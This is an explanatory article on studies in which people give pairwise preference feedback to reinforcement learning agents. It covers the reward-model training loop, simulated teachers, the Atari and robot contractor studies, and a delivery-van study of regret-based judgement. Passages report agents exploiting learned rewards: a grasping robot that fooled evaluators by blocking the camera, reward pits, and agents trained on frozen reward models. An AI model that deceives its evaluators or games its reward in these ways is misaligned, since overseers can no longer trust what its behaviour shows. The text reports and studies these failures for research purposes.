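# Studies of real people giving pairwise preference feedback to reinforcement learning agents

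## How comparisons train an agent, and why researchers simulate the people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the reward as a formula, such as points for a robot's forward speed minus a penalty for falling over. For many tasks, such a formula is hard to write. Few people could write one for a good backflip, but most can recognise a good backflip when they see it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns what to aim for from many such choices.

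Most experiments on the method nevertheless leave the person out, usually substituting a program that answers every comparison from a reward formula the researchers already have. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on anyone but the authors. The evidence on whether these methods work with human teachers therefore comes from a fairly small set of studies, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how the training works and of the assumptions built into the substitute program.

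### The training loop

Most current methods follow the design of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Two neural networks do the learning. The policy chooses the agent's actions, and the reward model scores them in place of the formula that nobody wrote. Training goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, typically a simulated robot or a video game, and the software records what happens.
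2. The software cuts short segments from the recordings and pairs them up. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds.
3. A teacher watches both segments and picks the better one.
4. The software refits the reward model so that its scores agree as well as possible with all the answers so far.
5. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward. The agent's behaviour changes, which supplies new segments for step 2.

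Using a reward model saves a lot of human time. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and if a person had to reward each action directly, learning would stall while the agent waited for the next reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as a reason for indirect feedback. A reward model can score every action without a person. Christiano and colleagues collected human answers on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. They ran the agents, collected answers and refitted the reward model at the same time, so that no step had to wait for the others.

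Because the teacher gives so few answers, the choice of pairs to show matters. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. This is a crude way to find informative questions, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each time step of a segment, and the sum of those numbers is the segment's total. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two totals into the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment:

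$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals. If they are 3 and 2, the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or a 73% chance that the teacher picks the first. If they are 3.1 and 3, the chance is only about 52%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores to a standard range before training the policy on them.

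Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \ln P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y) \ln P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example with totals of 3 and 2, choosing the first segment adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.31, so an answer to which the model assigned a lower probability changes its parameters more. A tie moves the two totals closer together. If the teacher cannot compare the segments, the software discards the question.

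The formula also makes debatable assumptions about how people judge. It implies that they err often when two segments have similar rewards and almost never when the rewards differ greatly. With a gap of 5, the predicted chance of choosing the higher-reward segment is above 99%. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated people's accuracy, since a person can press the wrong key even on an easy question. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The formula also assumes that people judge a segment by the reward collected in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests the rival idea that they judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones.

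### The simulated teacher

The simplest simulated teacher has access to the reference reward, the hand-written formula that researchers hide from the agent. It adds up that reward over each segment, which gives the segment's partial return, and picks the higher one every time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, objected that no person is so consistent. Their benchmark, a set of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, comes with a teacher whose flaws researchers can switch on. The program first checks whether to skip the question, then whether to call a tie. Otherwise it chooses a segment, and finally it may reverse its own choice. Lee and colleagues compared six versions:

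| Version | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | no flaws | always picks the higher partial return |
| Stoc | β = 1 | picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | gives each time step 10% less weight than the one after it |
| Equal | tie threshold | answers "equal" when the partial returns are close |
| Skip | skip threshold | gives no answer when neither segment earns enough |
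| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten, whatever the pair |

The constant β multiplies both totals in the Bradley-Terry formula. The teacher guesses when β is zero, and its answers approach the oracle's as β grows. The accuracy of a teacher with β = 1 depends on the units of the reward, since doubling all the rewards doubles the gaps between totals and makes the teacher more accurate. The short-sighted version imitates someone who remembers mainly the end of a clip. In a segment of 50 time steps, the length Lee and colleagues used for walking tasks, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

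The thresholds for ties and skips rise as the agent earns more. Each is a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over a segment's length. An agent that collects 500 points in 1,000 time steps averages 25 points per 50-step segment, so the program calls a tie if two segments differ by less than 2.5 points and skips the pair if the better one earns less than 2.5.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both performed fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that called ties or skipped questions. Ties and skips even helped on a four-legged walking task. But both algorithms often performed poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers, which gave wrong answers. This result made reversed labels the standard test of robustness. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites it as the reason for building a method that filters out answers that clash strongly with the reward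 model's predictions. Researchers still use the B-Pref flaws. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines five of them in one simulated teacher, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to a format in which users judge single segments.

Researchers simulate people mostly to save time and money. An experiment with two algorithms, six teachers, four tasks and ten runs of each combination requires 480 training runs. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds per answer. At four seconds per answer and 1,000 comparisons per run, a modest number by B-Pref's standards, people would need more than 500 hours to answer all the questions. A program answers instantly, and it gives every laboratory the same teacher, so a difference between two results cannot come from a difference between two groups of volunteers.

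Simulating the people requires assumptions about them. A simulated teacher's choices reflect everything in the reward formula, including things no viewer can see. The standard formulas for simulated robots penalise large torques at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed that term because torques do not show up on video. The choices also ignore everything outside the formula. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study in which five volunteers compared segments, most sometimes preferred the lower-scoring segment because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. Simulated choices are also always transitive, so a teacher that prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. *ICPL* (2024) used a simulated teacher and listed intransitive human preferences among the things such a teacher could miss.

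Adding random errors may not fix this, because human errors are probably not spread evenly. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that people make mistakes mainly when two clips look alike or the decisive detail is hard to spot. They built simulated teachers whose errors cluster on particular kinds of pair, and trained agents with the RIME filter. At an error rate of 10%, agents earned a lower return with clustered errors than with evenly spread ones in 83% of the cases on three walking and running tasks. The individual differences are uncertain, because each condition had five runs and results varied widely between runs.

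Errors can also be harmless when they are clustered. When an AI model that reads images served as teacher in a pole-balancing task, it got 46% of the comparisons wrong, but most of these errors were on pairs of near-identical pictures, and the agent still reached a return of −201. Errors spread evenly at the same rate led to a return of −2,237. So an error rate alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will learn. Li and colleagues left the question of how often people make these kinds of errors to future user studies.

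### What a study with people has to settle

Researchers who use a real person instead of a program must make decisions that a simulation let them ignore, including whom to recruit. Christiano and colleagues mostly hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, although an author did the labelling for two of the robots. The main human experiment in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) had a single participant, an expert who already knew preference-based learning and both benchmarks. Success with an expert shows that the method can work with a human, but provides little evidence of how well it would work with a newcomer.

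Instructions also vary between studies. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Participants in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* learned the reward by playing practice episodes before they compared anything. Volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* saw each segment's return printed above the clip as a tiebreaker. These choices affect how to interpret disagreement with the reference reward. It suggests an error or a different way of weighing a segment if participants have learned the formula, but participants who haven't may simply want something else from the robot.

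The answers a study allows also affect how accurate its labels look. A forced choice produces a label for every pair, even when the person has no opinion. An "equal" button keeps such pairs in the data as ties, while a "can't tell" button removes them, and removing hard pairs tends to make the remaining labels look more accurate. Few studies offer the same buttons, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

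Comparisons can be collected online, where people answer while the agent trains and the questions follow its changing behaviour, or offline, where they label a fixed set of recordings once. Christiano and colleagues compared the two with simulated answers, and agents trained only on early questions did badly. One that played the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Offline collection still has a practical advantage for research on people, because everyone can label the same pairs and researchers can measure how far they agree. Online, each person's answers shape the agent and hence the next questions, so no two participants see the same material.

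A study that compares two methods can use a within-subjects design, in which each participant tries every condition, or a between-subjects design, in which each tries only one. The guidelines in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) favour the within-subjects design for small samples, because each person serves as their own comparison and differences in skill cancel out. However, people improve or tire between the first condition and the second, so researchers vary the order. In *Synthetic TLX* (2026), a study of mental workload in computer tasks, each group had 18 people because three conditions can be ordered in six ways and 18 is a multiple of six. The researchers calculated that 54 people per task would give them a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Studies of preference-based learning seldom have close to that many participants. The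 type of design they report also needs checking, since Muslimani and Taylor call theirs between-subjects although each participant taught both of the algorithms being compared.

Finally, researchers must choose what to measure. Label agreement is the share of comparisons on which the person and the simulated teacher give the same answer. Agent performance is the trained agent's score on the reference reward, often reported as a normalized return. Lee and colleagues, for example, divide the agent's score by that of an agent trained directly on the reference reward. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which participants rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

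Good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on another. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rating single segments often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns, yet agents trained on their ratings did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ones. Low agreement with a reference reward can also be ambiguous. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two sets of human labels for a simulated hand manipulating a pen, 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the reference reward, and it describes this as noise. But guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time, so at least some of the labellers were probably judging by a different standard.

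### Random seeds and the cost of repetition

Chance plays a large part in any training run. A number called the random seed fixes the network's starting values and the agent's exploratory moves, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so researchers comparing two methods with five runs each could mistake a chance difference for a real improvement.

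Repeating training runs makes the measured score more precise, up to a point. For *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, researchers trained each method with 20 random seeds and tracked the margin of error on the final score. The margin fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and improved little after that. On two tasks, the margin at three seeds was misleadingly small because the first few runs happened to produce similar scores.

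No people took part in either experiment, so an extra run needed only computing time. When a person teaches the agent during training, a new seed produces new behaviour, new segments and a new set of questions for someone to answer. Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs for each simulated result, but each of their human results is a single run. The expert in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* trained four agents at once on each task, which still gave only two runs per method. Muslimani and Taylor had each participant supply one run of each algorithm, at 1 to 1.5 hours per task. Each repetition in their study changes both the seed and the person, so the spread of the results combines chance differences between seeds with differences in how people answer.

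Collecting answers offline avoids most of the expense, because one set of answers can train any number of agents. But the repeated runs then all use the same people's answers, so a narrow margin of error across seeds does not show how the method would have done with a different group of teachers.

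## Contractors teaching Atari games and simulated robots, 2017 and 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested their method with human teachers on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hired contractors for nine Atari games, including six from the earlier study, and used a different learning algorithm. Both teams also trained agents on the same tasks with a simulated teacher, so the two papers give an early measure of how much better or worse an agent performs when people answer the questions instead.

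### The contractors' instructions

In the 2017 study, contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and judged one pair of clips after another on a web page. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 seconds for games. Contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each game took 5,500. Different contractors could label the same training run.

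Along with short task descriptions, contractors were given general guidance to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. They played each game for five minutes before labelling it. While labelling, they had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left, and treat a clip that began after the agent's death as average play. The robot instructions resembled reward formulas written in words. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height broke ties. For Reacher, a robot arm, staying at a medium distance from the target throughout the clip was better than being close for part of it and far away for the rest.

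The experiment tested how well contractors could communicate a goal that someone else had written down, not what they themselves wanted from a robot. It therefore makes sense to score the agents on the reference reward.

Christiano and colleagues also removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the game screen and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, since an early ending would have revealed to the agent that falling was bad.

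### Results on robots and games

On most robot tasks, human answers were slightly less useful than simulated ones. To do equally well, the agent needed about twice as many human answers as simulated ones at worst, and the same number at best.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which did significantly better with human teachers. Christiano and colleagues credited their instruction to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The reference reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. The human teachers were therefore using a different and better definition of the task, which the researchers had given them. This is good evidence that a sentence of English can work better than a hand-written formula, but weak evidence that people judge clips better than a program does.

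In the Atari games, the contractors usually did as well as the simulated teacher or slightly worse. Their 5,500 answers often had about the same effect as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this may have been because contractors made mistakes, because different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, or because uneven working hours concentrated the answers on a narrow range of situations. They did not test which of these factors contributed.

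Human teachers did best on Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. A3C, the standard learning algorithm in these experiments, explores by making random moves and rarely overtakes anyone, so it learns almost nothing from the score. A simulated teacher that uses only the score has the same problem. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they taught beat A3C trained on the real score. Rewarding progress in this way is called reward shaping.

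But the contractors' advantage over simulated answers at Enduro seems to have depended on the algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues replaced A3C with DQN, another standard method, and their agents scored about 1,600 with simulated answers, compared with zero for the 2017 agents. The contractors had made up for the 2017 agents' poor exploration, a problem DQN could overcome without them.

On Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the human-taught agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), three of Christiano's co-authors, wrote in the blog post *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout.

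On the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than agents trained directly on the reference reward, even though the simulated teacher based its answers only on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that published the paper, found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by how well the agent is likely to do afterwards, so their answers already contain some shaping.

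In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) simulated teachers who judge the quality of decisions, and found that agents learned faster from the reward fitted to those judgements than from the true reward. This might help explain the result with human teachers on Enduro. It cannot explain the result with 1,400 simulated answers, because that simulated teacher judged each clip only by the reward within it. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues mention two more mundane possibilities: a change in the relative scale of the rewards and a training setting that encourages exploration.

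### One run per task

For each task, the 2017 paper compares a single run using human feedback with the average of several runs using simulated feedback. Even if the two kinds of feedback were equally good, the human run would fall below that average about half the time, so a small deficit on one task is only weak evidence that human feedback is worse. The overall pattern is more convincing, because human feedback did as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse on most of the fifteen tasks. Large differences on individual tasks, including the successes on Ant and Enduro and the failure on Qbert, could still be partly due to luck.

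Results can depend on luck. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an independent attempt to reproduce the paper. Rahtz trained an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square, the project's simplest task, but when he ran the same settings three more times, only one run succeeded.

Researchers also cannot average out an accident when they have only a single run. The Hopper agent improved irregularly because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. The researchers wanted a quarter of the robot comparisons at the very start, from an untrained agent, and the rest at a gradually falling rate. The contractors only approximated this schedule, which a program can follow exactly.

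For Reacher and Cheetah, a running robot, one of the authors gave the answers because time was short. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, points out that researchers and hired labellers differ in expertise and probably in motivation, since researchers care whether their own model works. Without those two tasks, the robot evidence from contractors consists of six runs. The paper reporting these runs does not state how many contractors took part or how often they agreed with one another. A later crowd study, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human labels with simulated ones.

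### Teaching behaviour that has no formula

For behaviours without a reward formula, the researchers gave all the feedback themselves. They trained Hopper to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons and Cheetah to run on one leg with 800, each in under an hour. With about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

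OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares a backflip learned from human feedback with one learned from a hand-written reward formula. Researchers spent two hours writing the formula, and the resulting flip worked but looked less elegant. The human teacher spent under an hour answering questions while the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The comparison favours human feedback, but it involves only one behaviour, and the people who built the system both taught the agent and judged the outcome. They also knew which kinds of clip would help it learn. A contractor might have needed longer, but the paper offers no evidence either way.

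OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it was holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. A simulated teacher would not have revealed this failure, because it reads the object's position from the simulator instead of judging it from a camera image.

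### What the answers cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the 5,000 answers for one Atari run would take about five hours of work, costing $36 at the US minimum wage, and that renting a suitable computer for a day would cost about $25. That is one answer every 3.6 seconds, towards the fast end of the three to five seconds they reported. The table applies the same wage to the numbers of comparisons in the two studies. The last row uses Ibarz and colleagues' assumed rate of 750 answers an hour.

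| Task | Comparisons | Time per answer | Total time | Cost at $7.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot task, 2017 | 700 | 3 to 5 seconds | 35 to 58 minutes | $4 to $7 |
| Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 | 3 to 5 seconds | 4.6 to 7.6 hours | $33 to $55 |
| Atari game, 2018 | 6,800 | 4.8 seconds | 9.1 hours | $66 |

Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labour. In their blog post, Leike and colleagues thought the number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. The two views are compatible because an afternoon of answers costs a laboratory little but is a lot to ask of someone who wants to teach a household robot one chore.

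The estimate covers only the time spent answering, not the practice games, the waits when the server ran out of clips, or the work of organising shifts. It also covers only one successful run. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months, partly because he had to repeat runs with different random seeds.

Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time to understand even a short clip, so shortening it further saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer rose roughly in line with the length of the clip. For example, if a rater needed two seconds to get their bearings and then one second for each second of video, a half-second clip would take 2.5 seconds to judge and a 1.5-second clip would take 3.5, so the rater would see three times as much behaviour for 40% more time. Longer clips taught the agent more per comparison but less per frame. The researchers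 chose the shortest length at which answering time had begun to rise steadily. This gave clips of one to two seconds, a length that later studies often copied.

The allowance for 10% random answers limits how much a careless click can affect the reward model. Without it, if the model scores one clip ten points above the other and the person picks the lower-scored clip, that answer adds 10 to the loss. The allowance caps the predicted probability at 95%, so a single answer can add at most about 3, and mistakes are less likely to distort the model's scores. On an easy pair, the assumption implies an error rate of 5%, since half of all random answers are right by chance. Ibarz and colleagues kept the allowance and observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their own contractors, so the assumption was about right.

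### Nine games with an expert's head start

Ibarz and colleagues gave each agent recordings of an expert game tester to imitate before it began learning from comparisons. They did this to fix two weaknesses of the earlier method. An agent that explores at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, leaving the teacher nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also carry little information, a few hundred bits per hour of human work. In tests with simulated answers, the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration before any reward appears, agents without recordings made no progress.

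The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, had to judge only the outcomes visible in each clip. The full budget was 6,800 answers per game, including 500 given before the main training began. A second set of runs with human feedback used half the full budget.

In most games, human and simulated teachers did about equally well. People did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only on Beamrider, where Ibarz and colleagues thought the contractors had probably shaped the reward without meaning to. Human teachers no longer failed on Qbert. Their answers there missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had coloured one tile or two, but this mattered little over longer stretches of play.

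A reviewer for NIPS (2018) worried that human answers seemed "to nearly always perform worse" than simulated ones, and that the method might be of little use if people are bad at giving such feedback. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the contractors. The simulated teacher answered after every 100,000 steps of training, whereas people labelled clips about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. Agents with human teachers therefore spent longer learning from outdated reward models. With labelling every six hours, a full run would take about ten days, even though answering the questions takes only nine hours. Each human result was again a single run, compared with three for the simulated teacher.

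### How encouragement trapped the agents

Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to do well in the games that require exploration, because a person can see that an agent is heading somewhere promising before it scores any points. The contractors' labels did favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But the agents got stuck in what the paper calls "reward pits", repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

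This can happen because an agent collects the reward again every time it repeats the behaviour. Suppose the reward model gives +1 for walking towards a door and −0.4 for walking back. An agent that paces back and forth earns 0.6 on every round trip and can continue indefinitely without going through the door. If the reward for walking back were −1, pacing would earn nothing. Rewards don't encourage this kind of repetition when they add up to zero around every closed loop, but people comparing two short clips aren't thinking about loops. The contractors' instructions may have made the problem worse, since judging each clip on its own means ignoring how many times the agent has already approached the door.

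Researchers had already seen this problem when people rewarded agents with numbers instead of comparisons. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that people tend to give more positive than negative reward, so an agent that plans far ahead may circle forever instead of reaching the goal, which would end the episode. The problem can also occur with comparisons, because they do not determine the zero point of the reward scale. Knox and colleagues showed that if the learned reward around any loop adds up to a positive number, the best strategy is never to finish the task.

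Ibarz and colleagues cite MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, for the view that people are bad at shaping rewards. That paper's experiment found, more specifically, that people rated improvement, so the same step could earn praise or blame. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing a forbidden area, rating each step from −50 to 50. The researchers controlled the dog so that its third walk was always mediocre, while its first two were bad, mediocre or good, depending on the group. The first step of the third walk got an average rating of +9.8 after bad walks, −18.3 after mediocre ones and −10.8 after good ones. MacGlashan and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to teach, and attribute the problem to algorithms that treat the ratings as a fixed reward.

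Something similar may have happened in the Atari games. Heading for the door is worth encouraging while the agent is wandering aimlessly, but not once it heads there all the time. Ibarz and colleagues kept every answer throughout training, so early encouragement continued to influence the reward model. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers. No one has tested whether this difference affects reward pits, and Ibarz and colleagues describe the pits without counting how often they occurred.

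### Mistakes or a different goal

An agent with a human teacher can score badly because the reward model does not fit the contractors' answers, the agent is poor at earning the learned reward, the contractors made mistakes, or they wanted something other than a high score. Ibarz and colleagues examined these possibilities one at a time.

The researchers first plotted the learned reward against the game's own score for both kinds of teacher. In most games, the rewards learned from simulated answers followed the score reasonably well, which suggested that the reward model could fit the data. The rewards learned from human answers diverged from the score in the three games where human teachers did clearly worse. The comparison slightly favored the simulated teacher, because the researchers compared the only human run with the best of several simulated runs, which also used extra automatic labels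 from the expert recordings.

To find out how much of the gap came from mistakes, the researchers made the simulated teacher give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates of 5% to 10%, like those of the contractors, did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes could therefore account for part of the failure in that game but probably not for the failures in Pong and Breakout. This assumes that people's errors are spread evenly across kinds of clip. The researchers do not explain how they counted the contractors' mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the game score, the 5% to 10% would include answers that people gave on purpose.

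The remaining explanation is that the contractors had a goal other than the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked clips down when the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agents sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. The 2017 instructions for Breakout begin with "hit the ball with the paddle" and mention breaking blocks only afterwards. If the 2018 contractors read the same wording, some of their preference for hitting the ball came from the researchers.

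Human shaping helped on Enduro and Beamrider and hurt on these three games. In Enduro, catching up with a car nearly always leads to passing it, so rewarding the agent for catching up also promotes passing. In Breakout, hitting the ball usually leads to points, but an agent can also keep hitting the ball while scoring almost nothing, and a trained agent will tend to find a way to do this.

### Why the teacher could not leave

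Ibarz and colleagues also tested training without further feedback from the teacher. They took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward climbed steeply while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly.

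Leike and colleagues had given an explanation in their 2017 post. An agent keeps exploring after people stop giving feedback, so the reward model has to estimate the value of situations that nobody has judged. Some estimates are too high, and the agent learns to reach those situations. Continued feedback corrects these errors almost automatically, because as the agent repeats the behavior, it appears in more of the clips, people mark it down, and its reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score during online training, particularly with noisy feedback, but lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

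However, the frozen models had learned from simulated answers, and human teachers might not correct exploitation as reliably. They can mark down only behaviour that they can see in less than two seconds and recognise as bad, and a fragment of an endless Pong rally looks like competent play. Online feedback also corrects the agent towards whatever the teacher wants. The agents that dropped the ball for an easy hit had received feedback throughout training from human teachers who liked hits.

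McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined the frozen-model problem more closely on a simulated running robot, again with simulated answers. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of questions but kept the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained from scratch on its reward model did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-trained agent supplied mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy early stages that a new agent has to get through. A good score for the first agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the same answers can train another one. Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 study tested this by training new agents on a frozen reward model learned from people.

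## Whether people judge the outcome or the decisions: the delivery-van study

One reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper suspected that people consider what would happen after a clip ends when they judge it, which the standard formula does not allow for. W. Bradley Knox and five co-authors tested this idea in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (posted online in 2022, published in 2023). They taught online participants a simple driving game, including the value of every object in it, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

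### Two ways to score a drive

The player steers a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, one cell per move. Reaching the destination earns $50 and ends the game, while hitting a sheep loses $50 and also ends it. Every other move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. A coin in the cell gives back $1 and a roadblock costs another $1. Coins never disappear, so the van can collect the same one repeatedly, but at best each collection offsets the cost of the move.

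The standard account says that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over its $T$ moves:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

The rival account says that they prefer the segment with the lower regret. Calculating regret requires the value of a position, $V^*(s)$, which is the most money the van can still make from there with perfect driving. For a segment that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_T$,

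$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

The first term is the best result available at the start. The bracket is the best result still possible at the end, including what the van earned on the way. If every move was optimal, the two are equal and regret is zero, but any bad move makes regret positive.

Suppose a van is on ordinary road, six moves from the destination. Five moves cost $1 each and the sixth earns $50, so the van's position is worth $45. Van A drives three cells towards the destination and Van B drives three cells away from it.

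| | Value at start | Partial return | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van A | $45 | −$3 | $48 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = $0 |
| Van B | $45 | −$3 | $42 | 45 − (−3 + 42) = $6 |

Both vans spent $3, so a teacher who judges by partial return has no reason to prefer either. For a teacher who judges by regret, the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference in regret instead:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)}}$$

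With a difference of 6, the chance of choosing Van A is 99.8%. The two accounts can also predict opposite choices. A van that shuttles between two neighbouring coins breaks even, so its partial return is higher than Van A's −$3, even though it makes no progress.

### From 143 recruits to 50 participants

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers had to be in the United States and have completed at least 100 jobs with an approval rating of at least 99%. Each was paid a flat $5, which the researchers set after a pilot to come to about $15 an hour, so a typical session lasted about twenty minutes. The researchers collected no demographic information.

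Participants read the rules between practice games, each of which taught one or two rules. They then played twice on the map used for the study. Next, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell" for each pair. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. A quiz at the end tested whether participants had understood the game.

The researchers excluded 93 of the 143 participants, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers. Of those excluded, 58 had scored below 4.5 out of 7 on the quiz, a cut-off the researchers chose after looking at the spread of scores. The other 35 had at least once preferred a van that hit a sheep to one that did not. These exclusions probably improved the fit of both accounts, since hitting a sheep is the worst possible choice by either measure.

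Screening this strict is expensive. The work with participants cost $2,145, or about $1.18 per usable answer, compared with less than a cent for an Atari answer by Christiano and colleagues' estimate. (Payments of $5 to 143 people come to only $715, so the total presumably includes other expenses.)

### Pairs on which the accounts disagree

When both accounts favour the same segment, the participant's answer does little to show which account is right. The researchers therefore paired all the possible three-move segments, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much the segments differed in partial return and in how much they improved the van's position, measured as its value at the end minus its value at the start. Adding the two differences gives the difference in regret.

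They then sampled pairs across a wide range of these differences, including many pairs for which the accounts predict opposite preferences. They also varied whether the two segments started in the same cell and whether the segments ended the game. Each participant saw a random selection of these pairs.

The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on either formula. They took pairs with the same difference in partial return and checked whether answers still varied with the change in position. Only two differences, −$1 and −$2, had enough suitable data. In both cases, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which partial return alone cannot explain.

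### How well each account fitted the answers

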